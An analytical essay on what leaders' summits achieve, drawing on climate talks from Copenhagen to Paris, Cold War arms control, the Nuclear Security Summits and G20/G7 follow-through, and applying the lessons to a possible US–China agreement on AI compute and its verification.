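In Bali in 2007, governments gave themselves two years to finish a new climate agreement. Almost 115 leaders came to Copenhagen in December 2009 for the last days of the talks. The main negotiating text had grown that year to nearly 200 pages, with thousands of brackets around disputed passages, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). Despite the deadline, officials had not settled the hard questions, and at three in the morning on the last scheduled day most drafting groups still had little progress to report.

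The Danish hosts had prepared a shorter text that leaders could have worked from. Somebody leaked it in the first week, and developing countries objected that the Danes had written it without their knowledge. chinadialogue's *The BASIC ‘Copenhagen Accord’ revealed* reported that China, India, Brazil and South Africa had a rival draft. The argument over which texts to use took up a whole day in the second week.

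Late on the Thursday night of the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, the Danes gathered the leaders of some 30 countries to try to salvage an agreement. Todd Stern, Barack Obama's climate envoy, described what followed in an interview, the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast's *Todd Stern* (2019). The leaders worked until about three in the morning and came back at eight. China had sent an official in place of its premier, Wen Jiabao, and on Friday afternoon the Americans could not find him. When they learned that Wen was meeting the Indian, Brazilian and South African leaders, Obama walked in uninvited. Within about an hour, China had agreed to submit its pledge to the UN climate body and to let other countries examine its emissions reports through "international consultations and analysis", both of which it had always refused to do.

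Stern, who worked for Obama, says that Obama's intervention was the breakthrough. Chinese accounts credit Wen instead. According to Beijing Review (2010), a Chinese magazine, Wen told his delegation that a binding agreement was out of reach but that nobody wanted the blame for failure, and he decided on the spot to see the other leaders again. The American climate organisation C2ES says some of the progress came before the leaders' final meeting. On Thursday Hillary Clinton, the secretary of state, backed a goal of $100 billion a year for developing countries, which many African and small-island governments did not want to lose. According to C2ES's *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*, a Chinese vice-minister appeared to concede on outside scrutiny only after this. If so, issue linkage had begun to work on China the day before Obama found Wen, and the leaders turned an apparent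 concession into agreed text.

The leaders at Copenhagen did not obtain deeper emissions cuts. *Diplomatic frenzy at final day of UN climate talks* (Casey and Loven, 2009) reported that neither Obama nor Wen offered any new commitment to reduce emissions in his conference speech. The resulting Copenhagen Accord contained no binding targets. The leaders had not broken the deadlock over binding law that night, because the Danes had proposed months earlier to postpone binding law and seek political commitments instead.

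The leaders who negotiated the Copenhagen Accord had the authority to settle matters among themselves but could not bind the governments outside the room. Obama announced the accord to the press and flew home, and many delegates first learned of it on the internet. The Danish prime minister then asked the full conference to read the text and decide within an hour. Several governments refused. Bolivia's delegate took offence at getting 60 minutes to decide on the lives of millions, and Sudan's delegate called the accord's $100 billion a bribe. Most governments wanted to adopt the accord and thought the group behind it was representative enough, but the conference worked by consensus and could only "take note" of it.

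### The Obama–Xi announcement of 2014

Five years later the American and Chinese presidents announced climate targets together in Beijing. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025. China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, when about 20 per cent of its energy would come from non-fossil sources (National Law Review, *The Road to Paris 2015*).

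In January 2014 John Kerry, who had succeeded Clinton, asked what the two countries should do next, and someone on Stern's staff suggested that they announce their targets jointly when the presidents met in November. Stern proposed this to his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, shortly before Kerry visited Beijing in February, arguing that a joint announcement could build momentum for the Paris conference, according to South China Morning Post's *How a deal was sealed*. The two men had met dozens of times since 2009. Stern had visited Xie's home town and had taken him to a baseball game in Chicago.

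Obama wrote to Xi Jinping after Kerry's visit and raised the proposal in person when they met in The Hague in March, according to *Getting past “You go first”* from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. Xi was noncommittal. The Irrawaddy, a Myanmar news outlet, reports that American officials said the talks sped up only in September, when a Chinese vice-premier brought Obama a message from Xi to get the deal done, and that officials had largely finished it before Obama reached Beijing. But Stern and the White House adviser John Podesta were still negotiating over emissions targets while the crew prepared Obama's plane, Politico's *The climate deal that almost wasn’t* (2014) reports. Shortly before take-off, it was still unclear whether the two countries would make the announcement together.

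Xi's approval seems to have been essential, but he gave it through a deputy months after the meeting in The Hague, so his authority mattered more in this case than his presence. The date of the visit probably helped too, though accounts of a rushed finish don't show what the same officials would have agreed to with another month.

China had its own reasons to agree. Harvard's Program on Negotiation cites heavy international pressure and the chance to improve a frosty relationship through a fairly uncontroversial subject. Forest Trends' *How The Warsaw Climate Talks Spawned The New China-US Climate Deal* (2014) argues that observers should have credited the 2013 talks in Warsaw, where negotiators replaced the word "commitments" with "contributions" in their plans for the next global agreement. China could offer a contribution without taking on the duties of a rich country. The presidents also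 left the legal form open. In the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), they promised to work for "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force" in Paris. In Putnam's terms, negotiators had enlarged both win-sets by weakening the legal demands before the presidents chose their targets.

Stern recalled in Brookings' *Unpacking the Paris Climate Conference* (2015) that officials from all over the world told him that when they saw the announcement, they thought the Paris deal was going to happen. The two governments had led opposing camps for almost twenty years, and a minister's signature would not have had the same effect.

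### Paris, 2015

The organisers of the Paris climate talks invited leaders for the opening day, when Obama and Xi met again, and left the text to negotiators, who finished it nearly two weeks later.

The leaders could go home early partly because governments had already dealt with the most contentious numbers. Stern said that at Kyoto in 1997 the United States, Japan and the European Union had bargained over each other's targets, which 195 countries could not possibly do. For Paris, each government chose its own target. The Americans had proposed that governments publish their targets well ahead of the conference, so that other countries, journalists and researchers could criticise the weak ones. By the time of the conference, 186 countries had published theirs. In October 2014 the research group Climate Action Tracker had projected 3.6 degrees of warming. A year later it projected 2.7, still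 well above the goal of 2.

Following a proposal by New Zealand, negotiators made the Paris Agreement's reporting rules binding but left its emissions targets voluntary. The Kyoto Protocol had needed the US Senate's consent and had no chance of getting it. President Obama could join the Paris Agreement without that consent, and a later president could leave in the same way, as Donald Trump did twice.

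On the last afternoon, Stern found that the final draft said developed countries "shall" have targets, where every earlier draft had said "should". The arrangement nearly collapsed over this word, which would have made the targets binding. Kerry called the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, who did not know how the word had got in. The correction took 90 minutes because some governments began to work out what they could get in return for agreeing to it. Ministers and officials handled all of this without their leaders, because each delegation already knew what its government could accept.

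Stern gives much of the credit to the French hosts and to an alliance of more than 100 rich and poor countries, which formed only after a very hostile negotiating session in October. He also thinks years of work with China were essential. As a negotiator he may overrate negotiation, but he has as much reason to praise his president, and he did praise him for Copenhagen.

Copenhagen and Paris differed in more than when leaders attended, so comparing them does not prove that leaders should open conferences and never close them. By 2015 governments had given up on binding targets and had published their pledges, and the two largest emitters had settled their main dispute. Any of these changes might have saved an agreement even if leaders had arrived at the end. The text that leaders improvised in 2009 was also useful. The Copenhagen Accord asked governments to write their own pledges and register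 them with the UN body, which is roughly how the Paris Agreement works.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

An agreement on compute should be easier than one on climate in one respect. Stern worked with a group of 17 large economies that produced about 75 per cent of the world's emissions, but he still needed the other governments because three or four objectors could stop a UN conference. Computing power is so concentrated in the United States and China that their two presidents could do a great deal before any other government had to agree.

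Leaders would have to get a much harder promise accepted at home for AI than for climate. Under the Paris Agreement, governments report their own emissions and foreign experts review the reports, but no government has to let inspectors into its power stations. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, China resisted even a light review until the last two days. Scher and colleagues' draft AI treaty requires on-site inspections. If negotiators softened these to Copenhagen's "consultations and analysis", they would probably have no way to know whether anyone kept to the treaty's cap.

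A small lead also matters far more in AI than in climate policy. Scientific American's *U.S., China, India and Other Nations Arrive at Nonbinding Agreement* reports that Wen told the Copenhagen conference that China had attached no condition to its climate target and had not linked it to any other country's. This carried little risk for China, because if another country broke its promise, China would suffer a little more warming over several decades and its armed forces would be no weaker. A government that respected a cap on training while its rival secretly exceeded it might find within months that the rival had better cyberweapons or better military planning. Each side would therefore want its own restraint to depend on the other's, and would want proof that the other was complying.

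The Bonn bargain of 1978 needed no such proof. West Germany and Japan carried out their parts more than six months before Carter acted on oil, and nothing in the agreement protected them if he broke his word. They were allies of the United States negotiating about economic growth. Putnam expects foreign pressure to persuade people more often between friendly countries, and more often on economic than on military questions. Pressure from an adversary can provoke a backlash, so an American president who wanted a lower cap on training might do better if China did not publicly demand one.

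Voluntary targets did more for the climate talks than any other device, but they are also the hardest to carry over to AI. Two presidents could easily announce unverified caps that each country set for itself, but neither country's armed forces would rely on them.

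## What leaders learn from meeting in person

A government would demand less proof from a rival whose leader it trusted, and summit participants often say that trust comes from meeting. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that every negotiator he had talked to stressed personal relations with the other side, while most academic theories ignored them. His remark introduces *Roundtable XI-4* (Jervis, Stein and colleagues, 2019), a published debate on whether leaders of hostile states can come to trust each other.

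Theorists ignore personal relations because a leader who plans to cheat will say the same reassuring things as an honest one. They dismiss such assurances as "cheap talk". On this view, a sensible government would disregard a warm handshake and look only at costly signals, such as the withdrawal of an army from a foreign country. A cheat would avoid sending these signals because they use up resources or limit his later choices.

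### How a meeting might reveal intentions

Marcus Holmes's *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2013) uses neuroscience to explain what leaders learn from meeting in person. Some brain cells, called mirror neurons, are active both when an animal makes a movement and when it watches another animal make the same one. Holmes later expanded the argument into a book. In de Posch's (2018) summary, the brain's mirror system intuitively simulates other people's intentions, so two leaders in a room can each partly sense what the other means to do. A letter does not engage this system. Wong (2016) similarly argues that people who meet express intentions that impersonal channels lose or distort.

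Findings about brain cells are hard to extend to foreign policy, because seeing that a man is about to pick up a cup is much easier than seeing what he will do about Berlin next year. In laboratory experiments, people who try to spot liars do little better than chance. De Posch also mentions an old complaint that most of the evidence in the study of diplomacy consists of insiders' personal reflections.

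Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012) argue in *The Personal Touch* that leaders treat their impressions of each other as evidence of sincerity. This claim can be true even if the impressions are wrong. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) explains that leaders do this because people remember what they have seen and felt for themselves and give it more weight than a table of missile numbers, however reliable. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports from Britain in the 1930s and from the Carter and Reagan administrations. She found that politicians judged an adversary by its conduct and by their own impressions, while American intelligence agencies judged it mainly by its weapons. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, she says that leaders at the table think of themselves as intelligence analysts.

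Nicholas Wheeler goes further in his book *Trusting Enemies* (2018), the subject of the roundtable. He thinks meetings can change what leaders want as well as what they believe. Each leader must first accept that the other may be acting out of fear, and that his own country may have caused that fear. When they meet, each picks up signs of the other's character that seem hard to fake. They may then begin to see common interests and care about each other's security. In the extreme case, which Wheeler calls suspension, they stop calculating the risk of betrayal.

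Few leaders come to trust each other that much. George H. W. Bush liked Mikhail Gorbachev after their 1989 summit in Malta, but within months he doubted Gorbachev's promise not to use violence in the Baltic republics. Of Wheeler's three main cases, only the American–Soviet one produced both trust and an agreement. The Indian and Pakistani prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, did not bond at their first two formal meetings but did so over a private lunch in 1998. In *Social Bonding in Diplomacy*, Holmes and Wheeler look for conditions that make bonding more likely, starting from a sociologist's list: being physically together, keeping outsiders away, attending to the same thing and sharing a mood. A host can arrange a private lunch but can't ensure that the leaders share a mood, and Yarhi-Milo objects in a review of the book that the theory cannot predict which leaders will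 bond.

Trust may not even be necessary. Janice Gross Stein, the other reviewer, cites the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, who flew to Jerusalem in 1977 to address Israel's parliament while the two countries were still at war. He and the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, disliked each other intensely. Yet most of Israel's senior leaders correctly concluded that Sadat wanted peace, and after two years of hard bargaining the two countries signed a treaty that has lasted. Wheeler replies that Begin himself was not convinced and that Jimmy Carter had to mediate. On either account, the visit mattered because Sadat took a risk in making it, which fits the theory of costly signals better than theories about reading faces.

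### Commynes, Munich and Vienna

Philippe de Commynes, who advised Louis XI of France, wrote in his memoirs that great princes who want to stay friends should never meet and should leave their business to good ambassadors. One of his examples was a meeting of the French and Castilian kings in 1463, at which the two courts mocked each other's clothes. But Commynes also helped arrange a meeting that went well in 1475, when Louis and Edward IV of England talked through a wooden grille on a bridge at Picquigny and swore to a truce their envoys had already negotiated.

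In September 1938 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, flew to Germany to find out what Hitler wanted from Czechoslovakia. He wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". A week later Chamberlain came back with most of what Hitler had asked for, and Hitler demanded more. At the end of the month Chamberlain still went to Munich, where Britain, France and Italy agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region. German troops occupied Prague the following March.

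By Yarhi-Milo's account, Chamberlain had wrongly decided that Hitler's aims were limited before the two men met, and neither the German army's entry into the Rhineland in 1936 nor the annexation of Austria in March 1938 had changed his mind. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler would soon try to change the borders of eastern Europe. He based this largely on what Hitler and other Germans wrote and said in public. Chamberlain's impression of Hitler in person gave him false confidence in his belief that Hitler's aims were limited. That impression cannot explain the whole policy, since Britain was rearming and had reason to play for time.

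When John F. Kennedy met Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, the Soviet leader lectured him on ideology and threatened to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end Western rights of access to Berlin. Hall and Yarhi-Milo use the meeting as an example of a bad impression. Kennedy left shaken and convinced that Khrushchev was serious, and in July he asked Congress for more than $3 billion in extra military spending. He had learned something true about Soviet intentions, though he might have learned as much from the same words in a letter. What Khrushchev learned is less clear. Some historians think he decided Kennedy was weak and was therefore readier to put missiles in Cuba the next year. If so, he left the meeting with a dangerously wrong impression of Kennedy.

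Hosts also try to control the impression they make. The historian Sergey Radchenko recalls in ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* (2026) that Mao Zedong received Khrushchev in a swimming pool to show his superiority. Hosts more often flatter their visitors. Jon Czin, a former CIA official on the same programme, thinks that China gave Donald Trump a grand reception to gain some relief from American pressure, and that Xi Jinping, who is unsentimental about personal ties, uses such meetings to assess his visitor.

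### Geneva, Reykjavik and the INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first met in Geneva in November 1985, six years after the previous American–Soviet summit. They talked alone for much longer than their staffs had planned. They disagreed about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop ground- and space-based defences against ballistic missiles. But they jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", supported the idea of halving their nuclear arsenals, and agreed to meet again.

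Gorbachev proposed the next meeting, and the governments announced it only eleven days before it began in Reykjavik on 11 October 1986. The Americans expected a preparatory talk, but Gorbachev brought a package that would halve long-range nuclear weapons, remove all American and Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe, and keep both countries in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 for at least ten more years. He no longer insisted on counting British and French missiles. Experts under Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet general staff, worked through the night and agreed on figures for the long-range weapons.

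On the second day the leaders went further than anyone had prepared for. The Americans proposed abolishing all ballistic missiles within ten years. Gorbachev wanted to abolish all strategic weapons, including the bombers and cruise missiles in which the United States was ahead. Reagan answered that he would be willing to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev agreed.

| Subject | Position when the talks ended | What became of it |
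|---|---|---|
| Long-range weapons | Agreed: 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each | The same limits in the START treaty of 1991 |
| Medium-range missiles | Agreed: none in Europe, 100 warheads each elsewhere | A worldwide ban in 1987 |
| Inspection | Accepted in principle | Detailed rules in the 1987 treaty |
| Abolition within ten years | Discussed, but tied to missile defence | Dropped |
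| Missile defence | No agreement on tests outside laboratories | Gorbachev stopped making it a condition for medium-range missiles in February 1987 |

The agreement depended on missile defence, because Gorbachev would accept the package only as a whole. He wanted both sides to confine tests of space-based defences to laboratories for ten years. A defence that could stop 1,000 warheads would matter much more to a country that had cut its arsenal from 10,000 to 2,000, and Soviet planners feared that the United States might then strike first and shoot down the missiles they had left to retaliate with. Reagan saw the defence as insurance against cheating and offered to share it. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share its dairy equipment, so he could not take the offer seriously.

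According to the declassified American minutes, the argument came down to the word "laboratories". Reagan asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favour. Gorbachev replied that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he allowed tests in space, and Reagan said he had promised Americans not to give up SDI. Each believed the other wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons, but this did not help, because each was also thinking of what he could get accepted at home. They did not settle what counted as a laboratory, a question experts could have worked on for months. In 1987 Gorbachev offered a wider definition that included factories and test ranges on the ground.

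Linking the issues had produced the ambitious package and then caused it to fail. On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev separated the medium-range missiles from the rest of the package, and in July he accepted a worldwide ban on them. He and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington that December. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors counted the missiles at declared bases, watched their destruction and could return at short notice to check that none had come back. Each country also kept a permanent team outside one of the other's missile plants to check what left. The treaty lasted until 2019.

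### Did the meetings cause the treaty?

American intelligence agencies attributed Gorbachev's offers to economic weakness and his wish to stop SDI. Economic strain gave him a motive, but the agencies dated the Soviet Union's serious economic problems to the mid-1970s. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country until 1982, had offered nothing similar. The arrival of a new leader with a different policy explains the timing better. Gorbachev made his most important concession, treating medium-range missiles as a separate issue, during the fourteen months between Reykjavik and Washington, when he and Reagan did not meet.

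Officials had also done much of the work beforehand. Reagan had proposed a ban on medium-range missiles in 1981, and negotiators had spent years defining the weapons and disputing the numbers. In September 1986, three weeks before Reykjavik, the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspections of military exercises on its territory in a separate agreement in Stockholm. So the leaders' personal relationship cannot fully explain why Soviet officials let inspectors in.

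The meetings probably contributed something. Gorbachev told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, in 1987 that they now realised "how much the human factor means in international politics". He may have been defending his own diplomacy, but he had more direct evidence than any outside analyst. At Reykjavik he had seen that Reagan sincerely disliked nuclear weapons but would not trade SDI for their abolition. The second lesson may have been more useful, because it meant that holding out for the whole package would get him nothing.

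Reagan changed his mind about Gorbachev more slowly than accounts of their personal chemistry suggest. In December 1985, a month after they met in Geneva, he still said that Gorbachev was dedicated to traditional Soviet goals. Yarhi-Milo dates the start of this change to 1987, when Gorbachev made concessions on medium-range missiles. In 1988, the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and Gorbachev's plans for competitive elections persuaded Reagan that Soviet aims had changed. But Reagan also repeatedly cited his private talks with Gorbachev as a reason to trust him. He was also impressed when people whose names he had privately given to Gorbachev began to receive permission to leave the Soviet Union, though Gorbachev gave up little by letting them go.

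Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until late 1987, knew of the same concessions and thought none of them proved anything about Soviet aims. He had spent much less time with Soviet leaders, which fits the theory that personal impressions matter. But he had also been the most suspicious of the three leading officials from the start, so it is impossible to tell from this comparison whether his view came from limited contact or from his earlier suspicion. The intelligence agencies did not revise their view until mid-1989. They relied on their counts of Soviet weapons, which were too high. Reagan's personal judgement was probably closer to the truth than theirs in this case.

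### Singapore and Hanoi

Trump tried to start with the personal relationship. He met Kim Jong-un, the leader of North Korea, in Singapore in June 2018, without the careful preparation that usually precedes a summit. Kim promised to work towards the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", but the joint statement did not define the phrase, give a date or mention inspection. Trump said they had formed "a very special bond" and that he trusted Kim. According to South Korean officials, Kim spoke of his "unwavering trust" in Trump.

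Both leaders then showed some restraint. Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea, calling them provocative, without consulting Seoul or even the Pentagon. Kim refrained from testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. In his reply to the reviewers, Wheeler treats these steps as possible evidence that each leader had begun to take the other's fears seriously.

The second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, ended without an agreement. Kim offered to close the nuclear complex at Yongbyon in return for relief from the main UN economic sanctions. Trump wanted him to give up more, including facilities that North Korea had not declared. By May North Korea was testing short-range missiles. The United States and South Korea had continued to hold smaller military exercises, which the North took as a sign of bad faith. Trump said he did not consider the missile tests a breach of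 trust.

Stein concludes that a trusting relationship could not overcome the disagreement over substance. Wheeler thinks nobody outside the two governments can tell whether the trust was real, because they lack the private records that would show it. He and Holmes suggest that one or both leaders may have been "fake bonding", pretending to be friends to get better terms. A leader deceived in this way is worse off than one who never met his opponent, because he may make concessions he would otherwise have refused.

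The Hanoi and Reykjavik summits both collapsed because the leaders could not agree on a package. But officials left Reykjavik with numbers that both sides had accepted, which they could add to years of earlier drafts. After Hanoi, officials had no comparable text, and the friendly letters between the two leaders could not replace one.

### Trust and inspection

Trust helped Reagan and Gorbachev mainly by making them willing to begin. It may also have made inspection easier to accept, because a leader who does not expect an attack has less to fear from showing foreigners where his missiles are. Reagan never offered trust as a substitute for inspection. He often repeated the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", including at the signing of the INF Treaty.

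Both countries resisted inspectors. Once Soviet negotiators began to accept demanding inspections, American agencies and companies worried about having Soviet officials in their plants. In August 1987 Washington withdrew its demand for inspections almost anywhere at short notice. A good relationship with Xi might persuade an American president to let Chinese inspectors into data centres, but the agencies and companies would not have that relationship with him.

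Even a sincere leader can speak only for what he knows and controls. Vajpayee and Sharif trusted each other when they met in Lahore in February 1999, but General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's army chief, sent troops into the Kargil district of Indian-administered Kashmir and destroyed the peace process. Sharif later said the army had not told him about the operation, while Musharraf said it had briefed him. If Sharif was telling the truth, Vajpayee could have judged his sincerity correctly and still have learned nothing about the attack. Similarly, an AI company or a military laboratory might carry out a forbidden training run without telling the country's leader.

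The Soviet Union continued its secret biological weapons programme throughout the years when Reagan came to regard Gorbachev as a friend. It is uncertain how much Gorbachev knew at the time. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its laboratories, defected to Britain in October 1989.

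## How summit promises are carried out or undone

Most of the people who carry out a summit's promises did not attend it. A ministry has to assign the work, a treasury or legislature has to find the money, officials have to report back by a deadline, and parliaments have to pass any laws the promise needs. The work can stop at any of these points. Sometimes a permanent body tracks progress.

A summit's instructions may be too vague to follow. At Kananaskis in Canada in June 2025, the G7 leaders gave their ministers two tasks on AI (Kirton 2025, *G7 AI Governance*). The first was to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of the year, which they did at the end of October. The second was to "explore strategic investments" in governments' own use of AI, but the leaders set no deadline and asked for no specific result, so nobody could say when the task was finished.

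Promises of money often don't specify who will pay. Rich countries promised at Copenhagen to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but they never agreed on each country's share, and by the OECD's count they didn't reach the total until 2022. Other promises can be delayed or blocked by a legislature. The G20 leaders agreed in Seoul in November 2010 to give emerging economies a larger share of the votes at the International Monetary Fund, but the change could not take effect without the approval of the US Congress, which came in December 2015.

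Countries can fail to meet their reporting duties without anyone objecting. A 1979 convention on protecting nuclear material requires its members to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about their laws on the subject. Kees Nederlof, a former Dutch ambassador, writes in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) that only a small portion have done so.

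### The Nuclear Security Summits

That convention was one concern of four summits on keeping nuclear material from terrorists, held in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. In Prague in April 2009, Barack Obama had called for the first summit and set a goal of securing all vulnerable nuclear material worldwide within four years. A crude nuclear bomb is not very hard to design, but the highly enriched uranium or plutonium it needs is hard to get. More than 50 countries once held some of this material, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union had supplied research reactors to their allies. No binding international rules specified how well a country had to guard it, and no inspectors checked, because governments regarded security as their own affair.

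Fifty-three countries took part. Laura Holgate, the American sherpa, explains in the same volume that almost 200 leaders would have been too many to achieve anything. The organisers chose countries from different regions and with different views of nuclear weapons, hoping the rest of the world would accept what those countries agreed. Some governments resented the selection for years. Every participant had to accept each communiqué. The sherpas spent months refining the text and filled it with caveats as well as principles.

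They also avoided the need for consensus. The hosts encouraged each leader to bring a "house gift", a specific step that the country would take or had recently taken. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) found that leaders brought 60 of these in 2010 and that their governments had carried out more than 90 per cent by the Seoul summit. From 2012, groups of countries also offered joint pledges, known as gift baskets. Any participant could draft one and invite others to sign, and a government that disliked a pledge could stay out but could not block it. The pledges had between three and 35 signatories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Security Summits* calls this a promising model of "opt-in" cooperation and notes that governments later copied it in global health.

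In the most ambitious gift basket, from 2014, governments promised to write the IAEA's voluntary guidance on nuclear security into their own regulations. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nuclear security organisation, they also agreed to assess themselves, invite reviews by foreign experts and make sure their security staff were competent. The IAEA published the pledge as an official document so that any member could join. China and India joined in 2016, and the number of countries reached 36.

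Governments did much of what they had promised at the Nuclear Security Summits. Cann and colleagues count more than 1,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium recovered or eliminated by March 2016. The summits' website listed more than 3,200 kilograms, but that total started from April 2009 and may have included removals that had little to do with the meetings. Ukraine had pledged in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium, and it had none left when Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

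The summits also revived a neglected treaty. The 1979 convention covered civil nuclear material only while it was in transit between countries. In 2005 its members agreed on an amendment to cover storage and use as well, but the amendment needed about 100 ratifications to take effect. Only 18 of the countries that later attended the summits had ratified it before 2010. Another 26 did so in the next six years, and it came into force in May 2016. By mid-2018, 47 of the 53 participants had ratified it, compared with 69 of the world's roughly 140 other countries. Part of that gap is probably due to which countries were invited, since those with nuclear industries have more reason to care about such a treaty.

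Some claims overstate what the summits achieved. Kutchesfahani and colleagues report that the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from more than 50 to 22, but Cann and colleagues' figures show it was already down to 32 in 2010. Many of the removals had long been planned, and the summits sped them up. Governments chose their own house gifts and could bring work they had already finished, so a 90 per cent success rate is weak evidence that they would keep promises they would rather not have made. The summits also dealt only with civil material, as the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* explains. Military stocks make up 83 per cent of the total and are under no international standards, according to an expert cited in Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit*.

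Still, the prospect of another summit seems to have made officials do things they disliked, because no leader wanted to arrive with nothing to say. At a planning meeting for the Seoul summit, governments rejected a common form for progress reports and objected to reporting on promises that had no legal force. More than 90 per cent of them nevertheless published a report in 2012 and again in 2014.

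Russia owns more highly enriched uranium than any other country. It attended the first three nuclear security summits, but in late 2014, months after annexing Crimea, it announced that it would not help prepare the fourth. It did not attend that summit in 2016. Holgate says Russia then worked in other organisations against anything that looked like a legacy of the summits.

The leaders still taking part declared in the White House's *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué* (2016) that the summits had produced "tangible, meaningful and lasting improvements". They approved action plans for five bodies that would continue the work, including the United Nations, the IAEA and Interpol. They also left in place a Nuclear Security Contact Group, which, according to Gill's *Coming Full Circle* (2020), preserves the core of the sherpas' network.

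The momentum did not last after the change. American diplomats spent months asking governments to bring new pledges to a meeting of ministers at the IAEA in December 2016, with little success. Holgate says that the arguments came mainly from the countries that had been most active at the summits, which returned to their familiar positions on funding, disarmament and military material. Her account suggests that the IAEA's larger membership, about 170 countries, was not the main obstacle. By 2018, she wrote, working-level officials "often seem to have forgotten about the pledges their leaders made". She had good reason to present the summits as a lasting success, so her disappointment carries some weight.

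The finished work did last. The uranium was gone, about 30 countries had new laws or regulations, and the members of the amended convention met in 2022 to review it.

### The G20 and the Financial Stability Board

A standing body with its own staff might have kept the officials' attention longer. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, strengthened one during the financial crisis. They first met in Washington in November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. In their action plan, they assigned many of the 47 measures to finance ministers or a named organisation and set a deadline of 31 March 2009 for the urgent ones. They planned to meet again by the end of April.

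One measure concerned the Financial Stability Forum, a group of finance officials, central bankers and regulators that the G7 countries had set up in 1999. The G20 leaders told it to admit emerging economies, and it did so in March, before they met in London. On 2 April, they turned it into the Financial Stability Board, with a wider mandate and a stronger secretariat. The leaders were building on an existing body that already had an office in Basel, a chairman and ten years of practice.

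The board cannot make law, and its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Its members agree on standards, review one another and publish the results. Each country then has to change its own rules, which can be slow. In September 2009 the G20 leaders promised that traders would pass all standardised derivatives contracts through central clearing houses by the end of 2012. American regulators began to require this in 2013 and the European Union in 2016. The board's regular progress reports made the delay public but did not prevent it.

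Promises assigned to no particular body fared worse. In Washington, the leaders had also pledged not to put up new trade barriers for a year. By March 2009, World Bank economists had found that 17 of the G20's members had introduced measures that restricted trade.

The Financial Stability Board is still at work, but it had advantages over the Nuclear Security Contact Group besides its staff. Finance ministries had to deal with failing banks with or without a summit, whereas no terrorist theft of enough material for a bomb had forced governments to act on nuclear security. The G20 leaders also kept meeting every year, and nobody knows how well the board would have done if they had stopped in 2010.

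### Compliance scores and easy promises

Since 1996 the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has tried to measure how well governments keep promises of this kind. Each year its volunteers choose a sample, recently 20 promises, and look for what each member did about them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for keeping a promise fully or almost fully, 0 for work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or doing the opposite. The group converts the average into a percentage:

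percentage = (average score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) report in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* that the summit scored +0.61, or 80 per cent, for compliance. Kirton, who belongs to the same group, puts the average for all G7 summits at 78 per cent.

These figures are easy to misread because a promise that a government has started work on but not finished counts as half kept. A government that had started work on every promise and finished none would score 50 per cent. An average of 78 per cent could mean that governments fully kept only 56 per cent of their promises and had started work on the rest.

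The scores also do not show that the summits caused anything. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) does not require strict causality, so a government can earn a point for something it would have done anyway. The manual ranks evidence by depth, from a mention in a speech through money, staff and new programmes to changes in the law and its enforcement. But it also lets volunteers prefer promises that a government could carry out within a year, which may leave out some of the hardest ones. Another rule can lower scores, since a government gets −1 if the volunteers find no evidence for it.

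Between 2020 and 2024 the yearly scores ranged from 90 to 96 per cent, so 2025 was a marked fall. The United States was not the main reason. It scored 75 per cent for the 2024 summit, according to the G7 Research Group, and 73 per cent for 2025, while Germany dropped from 95 to 78 and Japan from 90 to 65. It does not follow that Germany and Japan became less reliable, because the leaders had promised different things. The wording of the promises varies a great deal:

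| What the leaders promised | Score |
|---|---|
| To "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" (2019) | 100% |
| To enhance border management and enforcement (2025) | 100% |
| To sustain programmes that help smaller firms adopt AI, including access to compute (2025) | 88% |
| To support countries facing debt problems (2025) | 56% |
| To develop a roadmap with minimum standards for trade in critical minerals (2025) | 31% |

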